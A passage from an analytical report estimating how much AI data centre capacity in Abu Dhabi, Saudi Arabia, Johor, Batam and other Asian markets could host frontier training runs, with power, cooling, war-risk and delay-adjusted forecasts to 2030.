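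If the sources are right, the largest cluster in the Gulf will be beside the air base. A developer that needed 1 GW in one place would have to accept the most exposed location, because the safer sites would be smaller.

How much training would slow if it were split between sites depends on where engineers divide the work. A large model is too big for one chip, so the chips in a group each hold part of it and exchange results many times within each training step. These exchanges have to take millionths of a second, so each group has to fit in a rack or a building. Light takes about a thousandth of a second to travel 200 km through optical fibre, so a signal between Abu Dhabi and the mountains of Fujairah would take about a thousand times as long as one across a large building. Chips in a group divided between the two places would spend most of their time waiting.

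Developers can still divide training between sites by giving each site a complete copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on different data and swaps its proposed corrections with the others at the end of each step. The delay of a thousandth of a second then hardly matters, but the volume of data does. For a model with a trillion weights, the corrections come to two terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, a link of 10 terabits per second would add 1.6 seconds, or 16 per cent. A link of 1 terabit per second would add 16 seconds, so training would take 2.6 times as long.

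Engineers can reduce this delay by compressing the corrections or by sending them while the chips work on the next batch. They can also let each site run many steps alone before the sites average their models, which cuts traffic, but the model can then learn less from each step. With strong fibre links between the Emirates, a spread-out campus could host one large run with a modest loss of efficiency, but a developer in a hurry would have less time to tune the software.

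What a split campus can train also depends on the size of each site. Khazna expects individual AI clusters to reach up to 250 MW, and it is designing most of its future data halls for up to 50 MW. A 250 MW cluster of GB300s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 59 days without links to other sites. A lone 50 MW hall would need about 294 days, longer than the nine-month limit. Dispersal would therefore make the absolute threshold only slightly harder to reach if the sites stay near 250 MW, but it would make the relative threshold much harder to reach.

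Splitting the campus across 16 sites protects it better than it protects any single training run. Losing one site would leave the UAE with 15 working, but a run that used all 16 would stop, at least until engineers restarted it on the others from the last saved copy of the model. Separate sites also take more work to build, since each needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and digging into a mountain will probably take longer than building halls on flat desert. The later phases of the campus therefore now look slower and more expensive to build than they did in May 2025, but also harder to destroy.

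### Saudi Arabia's targets

Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and, since November 2026, the oil company Aramco. Humain aims for 1.7 GW of data centre capacity in 2027, about 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

Saudi Arabia as a whole has far less than that today. Abdullah Al-Swaha, the communications and information technology minister, put live capacity at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021 and 440 MW in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. He said the kingdom was developing 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034. These national targets are close to Humain's own, so the government seems to expect Humain to supply most of the growth.

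Al-Swaha also said that the 467 MW were 47 per cent of the total for the Middle East and North Africa, which implies about 990 MW for the region. The Gulf Data Centre Association counts 1,055 MW in the six Gulf states alone, 476 MW of it in the UAE. The two sources evidently count differently, and whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia ranks first depends on the source. They roughly agree that each country has somewhat under half a gigawatt running. That capacity is spread over dozens of sites that serve banks, phone companies and government offices, and a large AI cluster has to be built in addition to them.

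The 2027 target of 1.7 GW is out of reach on current construction. The association counts 486 MW being built in Saudi Arabia, the most in the Gulf. Even if all of it opened in time and Humain also owned everything already live in the kingdom, the total would be about 950 MW. The 2030 target is more plausible. To grow from 467 MW to 3 GW by the end of that year, the country would have to add about 530 MW a year, nearly six times the yearly additions between 2021 and 2025. However, it could do so even if its growth rate slowed from about 60 per cent a year to 48. Large data centres also let a country add capacity in bigger steps than it could when a typical building drew 20 MW.

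### Humain's sites and customers

Humain's most advanced large project is at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. In late August Humain and the developer DataVolt announced a partnership to build 100 MW there, and by the start of September they had begun construction, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The 100 MW is part of a 360 MW first phase and makes up about 7 per cent of the announced 1.5 GW campus.

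In October the two companies signed a preliminary agreement with Nebius, which rents out AI computing, for up to 50 MW of the site's first 100 MW. Nebius would install its equipment in stages from the last quarter of 2027, although Arab News says the site's initial capacity will come in 2028. Either the first halls will open slightly before the rest or one of the dates is too early. Because Nebius rents to other companies, the agreement could help a relocating developer more than most such deals. But it isn't final, and 50 MW would be too little for a frontier run.

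Humain has invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh called Al-Saad, with an option to double it, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported in mid-October. MEED estimates the engineering, procurement and construction contract at $1 billion, or about $10 million per megawatt, which would not normally include the chips. Bidding, choosing a contractor and construction are all still to come, so the site is at least a stage behind Oxagon.

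Humain has also hired a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The campus would be larger than Abu Dhabi's, but the contract is for "early contractor involvement", in which a builder helps plan and design a project before the client commits to the full construction contract. All 6 GW count as planned until Humain makes that commitment.

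Other deals bring in customers and chips. In October Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 MW, of which 50 MW will go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That customer has taken 60 per cent of the new capacity before it opens, leaving at most 34 MW for any other company looking for a site. The customer might be a frontier developer, a cloud company or an ordinary business. If it is a frontier developer, it has already secured computing capacity abroad.

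The largest Saudi plan that involves a frontier developer dates from November 2025, when Humain and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced a 500 MW data centre in the kingdom. That is slightly more than the association counts as under construction in all of Saudi Arabia, Oxagon included, so most of the xAI project can't be under construction. If the companies build it, it would be the only Saudi site with enough power for a serious frontier training run, and SpaceXAI would have it from the start.

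Humain's loans also cover a grid connection for 1 GW but only 25 MW of chips. This order makes sense because substations and power lines take years to build, while chips lose value from the day they arrive. But chips are the expensive part of a cluster. A developer with its own money and permission to buy chips might find such a site attractive, since the grid connection is the part it could not buy quickly, but a developer hoping to rent a working cluster would find very little there.

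The table shows the training time for each block, assuming that all the power goes to GB300 chips at 35 per cent utilisation and that each block is at a single site. Humain may use other chips.

| Block | Power | GB300 chips | Days to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | 90,000 | 73 |
| Oxagon, first part, or Al-Saad in Riyadh | 100 MW | 45,000 | 147 |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | 38,000 | 175 |
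| Nebius at Oxagon, or the unnamed US customer | 50 MW | 22,500 | 294 |
| Chips that Humain's loans cover | 25 MW | 11,000 | 587 |

Only Stargate UAE could finish the run within 90 days. The 100 MW Saudi sites could do the same run in about five months, so they would be useful to a developer willing to trail the leaders. Smaller blocks would suit experiments or serving customers.

### Power, heat and security in the kingdom

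Saudi Arabia generates plenty of electricity. Peak demand hit a record 77 GW in 2025, about 24 GW of new capacity is under construction, and Al-Swaha said that 12.8 GW was available to support the data centre targets. An executive at the investment firm Graystone Capital, whom Arab News names only as Sayed A., estimated that data centres would need another 2.5 to 5 GW of firm supply by 2030. He thinks projects are constrained mainly by high-voltage substations, transmission lines and connection times at each site, and that grid connections will decide which ones open on schedule.

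Robin Mills, who heads the energy consultancy Qamar Energy, was less worried. He told the newspaper that the Saudi grid is comprehensive except in remote places, and that most data centres are near Riyadh, Dammam and Jeddah, where generation is plentiful. Even a good national grid can lack a substation next to a particular plot, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. It matters most for Oxagon, which Mills understands will run on local power. A campus there can't count on the national grid if a power plant is late, so its 2028 date is less secure than a similar date for Riyadh.

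Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said in October that Saudi Arabia could supply AI data centres with electricity faster than the US. He has a commercial interest in this claim, because his company sells turbines and is discussing further gas plants in the kingdom. He also said that the company's pipeline of turbine sales runs to 2032. A Saudi project that has not reserved turbines may therefore wait years for them, as an American one may, unless Siemens Energy sets aside production for the kingdom, which Bruch said it might do.

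Heat reduces the computing that each megawatt supports. In Saudi summers of 45 to 50°C, air-cooled chillers can take 35 to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity, according to King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. A site that draws 100 MW would then have an IT load of 60 to 65 MW, and at 60 MW Grok 4's run would take about 245 days. Sayed estimated that liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips directly, could bring a site's total power down to between 1.04 and 1.2 times its IT load. That would leave 83 to 96 MW of the same 100 for computing and cut the run to between 153 and 177 days. Humain's announcements rarely make clear whether their megawatt figures include cooling, which in the worst case changes the computing available by more than a third.

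The war has also reached Saudi Arabia. In October an attack hit the airport in Riyadh, the city where Humain is seeking bids for Al-Saad. Oxagon is on the opposite side of the country from Iran, so it should be safer than Riyadh or Abu Dhabi from the short-range weapons that have done much of the damage in this war, although long-range missiles could still reach it. On the evidence of late 2026, a developer that chose Oxagon over the UAE would get a smaller cluster a year or more later, but on a quieter coast rather than beside an air base that Iran has already attacked.

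## What is being built in Johor and elsewhere in Asia

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has about 1,110 MW of data centre capacity running, more than the UAE and Saudi Arabia combined (roughly 940 MW). It is also far from the war in the Gulf. But the capacity is spread across dozens of separate buildings, and less than 1 per cent of the space for rent is empty, so a developer that needed a training cluster soon would find almost nothing there. Its best chance in Asia outside China is probably a single 360 MW campus on the Indonesian island of Batam, just south of Singapore, which is due to be filled with chips during 2027 and 2028.

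### Singapore's overflow

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres. The city-state covers only 745 square kilometres, and its data centres use 7 per cent of its electricity, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas* (2026). The government lifted the moratorium in 2022 but kept new capacity scarce. It allocated 80 MW to four operators in 2023 and opened a second round, for at least 200 MW, in December 2025. The Independent Singapore, citing the rating agency Fitch Ratings, reports that the 200 MW provisionally awarded since then is far less than bidders wanted.

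Companies that could not build in Singapore went across the strait to Johor, where land and power were cheaper. Johor gained about $35 billion of investment from Singapore's moratorium, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The investors included Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba.

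Johor had only 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*. By 2023, four years after Singapore stopped approving new data centres, it had 94 MW. It added roughly another thousand megawatts over the next three years. In the first half of 2026 alone, operators opened more than 212 MW, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported in Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). That is slightly more than the first part of Stargate UAE. It increased Johor's capacity by 24 per cent in six months, or about 54 per cent a year, close to the 53 per cent that the property firm CBRE measured for 2025, according to w.media's *Malaysia and India top growth as power availability redraws data center footprint* (2026).

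A developer arriving in Johor now would find contractors, substations and lenders already in place, whereas in 2021 it would have had to wait for them to get organised. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre developer, raised another 15 billion ringgit from seven banks in October, bringing its Johor financing to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion. *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Arizton that building in Malaysia costs $8 million to $10 million per megawatt. At that cost, DayOne could build roughly 730 to 920 MW of data centres, excluding chips, if it spent all the money on construction.

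### Which count to use

Published counts of Malaysia's data centre capacity disagree widely. BMI, a sister company of Fitch Ratings, counts 925.6 MW live in 125 facilities across Malaysia, with 2.0 GW under construction and 3.1 GW planned, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI需求强劲 柔佛成马国数据中心龙头*. Cushman & Wakefield counts 1,110 MW live in Johor alone, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned there.

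Part of the gap may come from timing, since counts go out of date within months in a market growing this fast, but the firms must also differ in what they include. In November 2025 the property firm JLL put Malaysia's live capacity at about 835 MW, according to The Star's *Malaysia on track to become one of Asia-Pacific’s largest data centre markets* (2025), while Cushman & Wakefield's growth figures imply about 895 MW in Johor alone at around the same time. Some firms may leave out centres that cloud companies build for their own use, or count a finished hall only once a customer has moved in. Arizton forecasts 679 MW for all of Malaysia in 2031, well below what already runs in Johor, so it evidently measures something narrower.

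Estimates of future capacity differ even more. Knight Frank puts Johor's pipeline at 8,542 MW and JLL expects about 7,000 MW, whereas Cushman & Wakefield puts it at 3,088 MW. Knight Frank includes early-stage projects, which may have little more than a site and a plan to build.

Cushman & Wakefield's count is the most useful for judging when a site might open. It counts capacity as under construction only if work has begun at the site and the operator has announced an opening date, and as planned only if an operator has publicly committed to it. By this count, Malaysia as a whole has 1,039 MW under construction, about half of BMI's figure. Knight Frank's live total for Johor is also 1,110 MW, but the two consultancies' figures may not be independent. Both also give the same vacancy rate, 0.7 per cent, which suggests that they share data.

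Reports also sometimes mislabel the figures they repeat. Fitch Ratings gives Malaysia's planned capacity as 2,486 MW, which is Cushman & Wakefield's figure for Johor.

### Many buildings, few of them large enough

Johor's total capacity would be enough for a frontier cluster if it were all at one site. The tracking website Baxtel lists 31 operating facilities in the state, so the average facility has about 36 MW. A 36 MW site filled with GB300s would need more than 400 days to repeat Grok 4's training run, which is beyond the nine-month limit.

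The newer sites are larger. A joint venture of Telekom Malaysia and the Singaporean group Singtel is building a 64 MW centre in Iskandar Puteri, in the south of the state, which could do the run in about 230 days. ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, another Singapore company, plans up to 166 MW of IT load on a campus nearby, according to The Independent Singapore. A developer using every hall there could finish the run in 88 days, just inside the 90 used for the absolute threshold. However, the company is still financing the first phase and intends the campus for cloud services and scientific computing as well as AI.

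The largest concentration is a data centre park of 5.6 square kilometres developed by JLand Group, a company linked to the state government. About half of it is operating, and its electricity needs reached about 1,700 MW in August, according to Jawa Pos' *Malaysia Gencar Tarik Investasi Data Center Berbasis AI* (2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Kyodo. That exceeds Johor's total live capacity, so the figure must include power reserved for halls that are not yet open or full.

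A park like this could in principle hold a very large cluster, because its buildings are close enough to share a training run much more easily than sites in Abu Dhabi and Fujairah could. Leases are a bigger obstacle than distance. Companies from the US, China and Europe hold space in the park, and a developer would have to persuade several of them to leave at the same time.

The rest of the state also has little spare space. The 0.7 per cent vacancy rate covers only colocation (space that operators rent out), but even if that rate applied to all live capacity, only 8 MW would be vacant. That would fit about 3,500 GB300s, which would take five years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

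### The AI clusters in Malaysia

Most published figures for Johor don't separate AI chips from ordinary cloud servers. The best-documented AI cluster there belongs to YTL Power, a Malaysian utility group. YTL opened the country's first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in October 2025, according to Choy (2025), in *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*. It uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. YTL rents out the computing to public and private users in Malaysia through its own cloud service, according to The Exchange Asia's *YTL Power Completes Nvidia-Powered AI Data Centre In Johor*. The campus covers 1,640 acres, more than JLand's park, but most of that is room for expansion. There seems to be no confirmed count of the chips running there.

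OpenAI is the tenant that matters most for relocation. In September it signed a multi-year contract with Firmus, an Australian company that builds and runs AI data centres, for dedicated computing at two sites in Malaysia. The sites are due to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Both are still planned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*. Firmus (2026) expects its five unfinished sites in the region to be ready within 24 months, so the two in Malaysia may not open until the autumn of 2028.

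Neither Firmus nor OpenAI appears to have published OpenAI's share of the contracted capacity. The deal took Firmus's total to more than 900 MW, but that covers all its customers at seven sites in four countries (w.media, *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW*, 2026). If customers have contracted all 360 MW of Firmus's Batam campus, about 540 MW remains for the other six sites, and OpenAI's two sites probably total a few hundred megawatts at most.

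OpenAI therefore already has contracts in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia, the two foreign markets where a rival would be most likely to look for computing. If it had to leave the US, it could start with these contracts, provided Washington and the host governments let it keep using the chips. Chinese developers also rent computing in Malaysia, which leaves less for anyone arriving late.

### Electricity, water and permission

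Data centres could account for about 40 per cent of Johor's electricity demand by 2035, according to an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). Natazha Harris, who heads the state investment agency Invest Johor, told The Straits Times that the electricity and water utilities had drawn up master plans for 2030 or 2035 and had to bring the upgrades forward. The newspaper found more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri and estimated that about one in five had gone up since late 2025, though some may serve customers other than data centres.

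BMI regards the grid as the main constraint on the market. It also cites a new tariff for loads above 100 MW, which applies to the large sites a frontier developer would need. A cluster able to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days needs about 160 MW, whereas a 64 MW cloud centre falls below the threshold. BMI reports that some operators are already considering Thailand and Vietnam instead.

Electricity prices have also risen for smaller centres since Malaysia changed its industrial tariffs in July 2025. Knight Frank estimates that a 50 MW data centre running at full load could now pay up to 260 million ringgit a year, over 120 million more than before. That is about 14.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, up from less than 8 and twice the rate in Abu Dhabi. At the new price, electricity for a 1 GW cluster would cost about $1.3 billion a year. As in Abu Dhabi, the price would matter less than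 the wait for a connection.

Another new charge could help a newcomer slightly. Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, said in November that operators would pay for power they reserve but don't use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). An operator that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 would pay for all 100. Some operators may respond by giving up connections or looking harder for tenants.

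Johor increasingly expects new projects to bring their own renewable electricity. DayOne has gone furthest, with contracts for about 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries from the state utility, Tenaga Nasional. DayOne (2026) describes this as more than 1 GW of renewable energy, but that is the output in full sun. If the ratio of panels to steady supply were the same as at the Emirati solar project, DayOne's panels would supply about 290 MW around the clock, and Malaysia's cloudier skies would reduce that. The batteries could supply that much power for less than eight hours, so the campus would still draw on the grid before dawn.

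Johor's rules on water are firmer. Late in 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre whose cooling systems can use up to 50 million litres a day, the volume of 20 Olympic swimming pools. Operators can still build AI clusters by recycling water or using treated waste water. ZDATA, a Chinese operator, told Reuters that its Johor centre runs only on treated waste water, and Japan's NTT is installing a closed cooling circuit. A developer could do the same, but it would have to design the system before applying for approval.

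In February, residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protests against a data centre. People living near sites in Iskandar Puteri have complained of dust, noise and heat. The protests have not stopped Johor's expansion, but such objections cause delays. JLL found that 57 per cent of data centre projects worldwide were at least three months late last year. The causes included local opposition and problems with grid connections and equipment.

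A national body, the Data Centre Task Force, now vets projects as well. The Digital Ministry told parliament that the task force had approved 27 projects by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor and ten in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur. Only one was operating. By Johari's figures in November, 55 of 117 approved projects were operating, but his total probably includes projects approved before the task force existed. By either count, a developer applying for a new site would join a long list of companies waiting for the same grid engineers.

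These limits affect new data centres far more than existing ones. Fitch Ratings expects existing centres to benefit, because obstacles to building protect them from competition. Because building is difficult, a relocating developer would also want to take over a working site, which would give the owners bargaining power.

### Other Asian markets

The table compares the main markets other than China, which would raise different questions as a host. The live figures come from Knight Frank. *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (PropertyMarkets.news, 2026) reports Cushman & Wakefield's construction figures for Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok. The construction figures for Seoul come from Knight Frank and those for Singapore from Fitch Ratings.

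| Market | Live (MW) | Under construction (MW) | Large single site | Main users or investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 1,110 | 602 | ST Telemedia campus, 166 MW planned | Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba |
| Tokyo | 1,473 | not separated | NTT campus, 200 MW, from 2030 or later | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Google |
| Singapore | 1,118 | 25 | Jurong Island park, up to 700 MW planned | Microsoft, ByteDance and others |
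| Seoul | 738 | 187 | SK and Amazon in Ulsan, outside the capital, 1 GW planned | Amazon, Naver, Kakao |
| Mumbai | 774 | not separated | Blackstone and Panchshil campus, 500 MW announced | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Hyderabad | 151 | not separated | CtrlS park, 612 MW planned | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Jakarta | 316 | 395 | Digital Edge campus, 500 MW announced | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba |
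| Bangkok | 136 | 859 | DayOne campus, 115 MW in progress | Amazon, Google |

None of these markets has much spare capacity. If Knight Frank's vacancy rates applied to all live capacity, the eight together would have about 330 MW empty. Tokyo would have the most, at 85 MW, about half of what a 90-day repeat of Grok 4's training run requires. The true figures are lower, because the rates cover only rented space. Jakarta has a vacancy rate above 20 per cent, but 35 operators share the 267 MW on offer there.

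American cloud companies have committed more than $43 billion to **Japan**, but a new power connection in inner Tokyo can take up to 10 years. NTT is planning a 200 MW campus outside the city and does not expect to open the first part before 2030. Tokyo is also among the most expensive places in the world to build data centres, at $17 million per megawatt.

**South Korea** has the only project in Knight Frank's Asian survey that reaches a gigawatt. The SK Group, a Korean conglomerate, and Amazon have committed $5.1 billion to an AI data centre in Ulsan. At $10.5 million per megawatt, the low end of costs in Jakarta, that would pay for less than 500 MW, excluding chips. Building in Ulsan avoids Seoul's worst problem, getting approval for power. Since November 2025 developers have submitted 195 applications for power in the capital region, totalling 20 GW, and only four have passed. Knight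 Frank gives the approval rate as 21 per cent, presumably of the cases decided so far, against 71 per cent elsewhere in the country.

The Korean government is also buying chips, but on a smaller scale. Its 2025 programme spent about $1.1 billion on 13,000 GPUs spread across three companies. Even if all of them were GB300s in one hall, the cluster would be about a seventh the size of the first part of Stargate UAE.

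**India** had about 1,620 MW of data centre space for lease across seven cities in 2025, based on city figures in Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update*. In Mumbai, the largest market, AI accounts for 46 per cent of leasing. Two of the city's biggest projects are at an early stage. ST Telemedia is building the first 50 MW of a planned 400 MW campus, and the investment firm Blackstone and its local partner Panchshil have announced a 500 MW campus.

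Hyderabad is smaller today but has a site that could matter sooner. CtrlS, an Indian operator, has secured 250 MW of power for the first phase of its 612 MW park. That is enough for a serious cluster if one customer took it all, but the park is open to many. The Japanese company NTT Data and its partners are developing a 400 MW "AI focused cluster" in the same city for up to 25,000 GPUs. That many GB300-class GPUs would need only about 55 MW, so either most of the chips would come later or most of the power is for other uses. Knight Frank's survey covers only Mumbai and Hyderabad in detail, so a large campus elsewhere in India would not appear in it.

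**Thailand** has 859 MW of data centres under construction and 136 MW live. Much of the new capacity may take years. Knight Frank expects only 402 MW to be live in Bangkok by 2027, less than half of Thailand's capacity now live or under construction. The ten largest operators there have plans and sites totalling 3.9 GW, of which 39 MW is running. The national power company has committed about 31 billion baht to strengthening a grid designed for factories, and when the data centres open will depend largely on the pace of that work.

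### Batam, the first likely host

Batam is the strongest candidate because one operator plans to fill a single campus there with AI chips. Firmus is developing the 360 MW site with DayOne for up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators, according to Verdict's *Firmus, Nvidia partner to build 170,000-GPU AI facility in Indonesia*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator, close to what a GB300 and its share of the network draw, which suggests that nearly all of the 360 MW is for computing equipment and little is for cooling.

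Firmus plans to install the chips through 2027 and 2028. If they arrive at an even pace, the campus will pass 160 MW around the end of 2027 and could then repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Once full, it could do so in about 40 days with GB300s, and faster the more Vera Rubin systems Firmus installs instead. Batam would reach the absolute threshold about a year after Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, if both keep to schedule. It would remain far from the relative threshold, since at the end of 2028 the full campus would draw about a sixth as much power as Microsoft's 2.3 GW site in Wisconsin, the largest project Epoch AI expects by then.

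Firmus does not name the Batam customers, but it seems to have many already. Based on current commitments, it expects contracts worth $25 billion to $30 billion over the first six years. That is roughly $3 per hour for each of 170,000 chips running day and night. This looks like a normal rent for a recent Nvidia chip, so the commitments may already cover most of the campus. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, will also take a share of the cloud revenue under an agreement that runs until 2034, so an American company will have a financial interest in who rents the machines.

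The other contenders are further behind or harder to judge. OpenAI's two Malaysian sites could open at about the same time, but their size is unknown and they already have a tenant. Ulsan could eventually be larger than Batam, but its funding would not yet pay for a full gigawatt. In Hyderabad, CtrlS has the power for a first phase but has not announced an AI customer large enough to fill it. A developer that wanted a single Asian cluster before 2028 would probably have to buy out a tenant, most likely in Johor or Batam, and would get a few hundred megawatts at most.

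## How much of the announced capacity could be running by 2030

Companies and governments have announced about 12.6 GW of data centres for the Abu Dhabi campus, Saudi Arabia, Johor and Batam by about 2030, including those already running. About half of that, 6 GW, will probably be running by the end of 2030, but the total could be under 4 GW or over 8 GW. These estimates include all live capacity, and assume that capacity under construction will open later than promised and that only a fraction of planned capacity will open at all. The assumed delay and fraction are based on how well large data centres elsewhere have kept to their dates.

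### How late large data centres open

The most quoted figures come from Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy and data centre projects. Its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) covers 777 sites larger than 50 MW announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only 5 GW of that was under construction in February. The other 11 GW showed no sign of building work, although a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang concluded that 30 to 50 per cent of the year's capacity could be late.

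According to Wang, 26 per cent of expected capacity was delayed in 2025. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) gives the same figure as a share of 110 projects, so it is unclear whether it refers to megawatts or sites. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, and smaller and newer developers were late most often.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject this picture in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a rival dataset. Their forecast of the capacity that the biggest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent in the six months to June, and their forecast for rented capacity changed by less than 5 per cent. They think Sightline's list is weighted towards well-publicised projects by inexperienced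 developers.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right because they made different comparisons. Sightline compared openings with what companies had announced. SemiAnalysis compared its forecast with an earlier version that already left out projects without equipment or a power connection, and a steady forecast doesn't prove that the buildings opened. Together, their findings suggest that a site under construction in the Gulf or Asia will usually open some months late, and that an announcement alone is weak evidence that anything will open.

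SemiAnalysis also describes delays at a New Jersey site for Nebius, the company that may take half of Oxagon's first 100 MW. In March 2025 the builder planned to deliver 50 MW in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, which was still fast for the industry, because suppliers delivered late and fitting the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the shell. At the end of 2025, when 100 MW should have been running, about 25 MW was. Even well-funded projects can be delayed by years. Oracle told investors in June that its New Mexico campus would reach customers in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because the gas pipeline that would power it has no approved route.

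Satellite images suggest that delays of a few months are common. The analytics company SynMax found about 40 per cent of US sites at risk of delay, with major projects likely to run more than three months late (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). JLL's worldwide figure for last year was higher.

Planned projects fare much worse. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) gives figures from the research firm GlobalData for 583 projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 526 had not begun construction, and GlobalData rated just 31 of those (6 per cent) as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as medium and 108 as low. Few projects could have started within a year or so of being announced, but 387 projects from 2024 and 149 from 2023 had not started either. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is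 more optimistic, putting announced capacity worldwide at over 200 GW and forecasting that more than 100 GW will open within five years. Some of that is already under construction, so the completion rate for purely planned sites must be below half.

Nobody seems to have published a slippage rate for the Gulf or South-East Asia alone. The nearest evidence is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. It estimates that projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the US and 40 in South Korea. These estimates draw partly on announced timelines, and they leave out early permitting, the war with Iran and the year or so that a 100 MW site takes to fill up. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first 147 MW running in 13 months, while the company Colt took six years after buying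 land in Mumbai to start operating a 100 MW centre.

Stargate UAE has slipped a little. In June, a promotional Khaleej Times article, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the first phase, presumably the first 200 MW. That quarter ended more than two months ago, although G42 had promised the phase only for some time in 2026.

### Applying the discounts

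In the estimate below, capacity under construction opens evenly over the 18 months after the date of the count, the long end of Wang's building times. The high case has no delay. The middle case delays the whole schedule by six months and the low case by 12, the delays Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for a short and a prolonged war in the Gulf.

The estimate counts 5 per cent of announced planned capacity in the low case, 25 per cent in the middle case and 50 per cent in the high case. The lowest rate is close to GlobalData's share of highly likely projects, the highest is TechInsights' ratio, and the middle one is a value chosen between them. The estimate also assumes that no planned capacity opens before 2029, except in the high case, where a third of the total is running by the end of 2028. These rules are judgements made for this estimate, and no published source supplies them as a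 set.

The Saudi inputs are 467 MW live, 486 MW under construction and 2,047 MW planned. The planned figure is what the kingdom still needs to reach its 3 GW target for 2030. Using it avoids having to put a figure on Humain's 6 GW campus, which no one yet has a contract to build. The Johor inputs are Cushman & Wakefield's mid-2026 figures of 1,110 MW live, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. Batam counts as under construction, with chips arriving evenly through 2027 and 2028 as Firmus intends, which is generous if the halls have yet to go up.

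Abu Dhabi is the hardest to classify. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is under construction and due at the end of 2026. The other 800 MW of the first phase has a schedule, but the trade association's construction figures are too low to include much of it. The high case counts the 800 MW as under construction. The middle case assumes that the 22 months from approval to operation start now, so 250 MW opens in October 2028 and another 250 MW follows each quarter until the phase is complete. It also assumes that any groundwork already done makes up for the usual delays. The low case counts all 800 MW as planned. Every case counts the 4 GW beyond the first phase as planned.

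| Capacity running, in MW (low / middle / high) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, UAE-US AI Campus | 200 / 200 / 730 | 200 / 450 / 1,670 | 440 / 2,000 / 3,000 |
| Saudi Arabia, all data centres | 470 / 630 / 790 | 790 / 950 / 1,290 | 1,060 / 1,460 / 1,980 |
| Johor, all data centres | 1,310 / 1,510 / 1,710 | 1,710 / 1,710 / 2,130 | 1,840 / 2,330 / 2,960 |
| Batam, Firmus campus | 0 / 90 / 180 | 180 / 270 / 360 | 360 / 360 / 360 |

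The market's recent pace provides a check on the Johor row. If operators kept adding 212 MW every six months, as they did in the first half of 2026, Johor would have about 1,750 MW at the end of 2027, 2,170 MW a year later and 3,020 MW at the end of 2030. That is within 3 per cent of the high case. The middle case therefore assumes slower growth, which seems reasonable given Johor's new tariffs, water rules and crowded grid.

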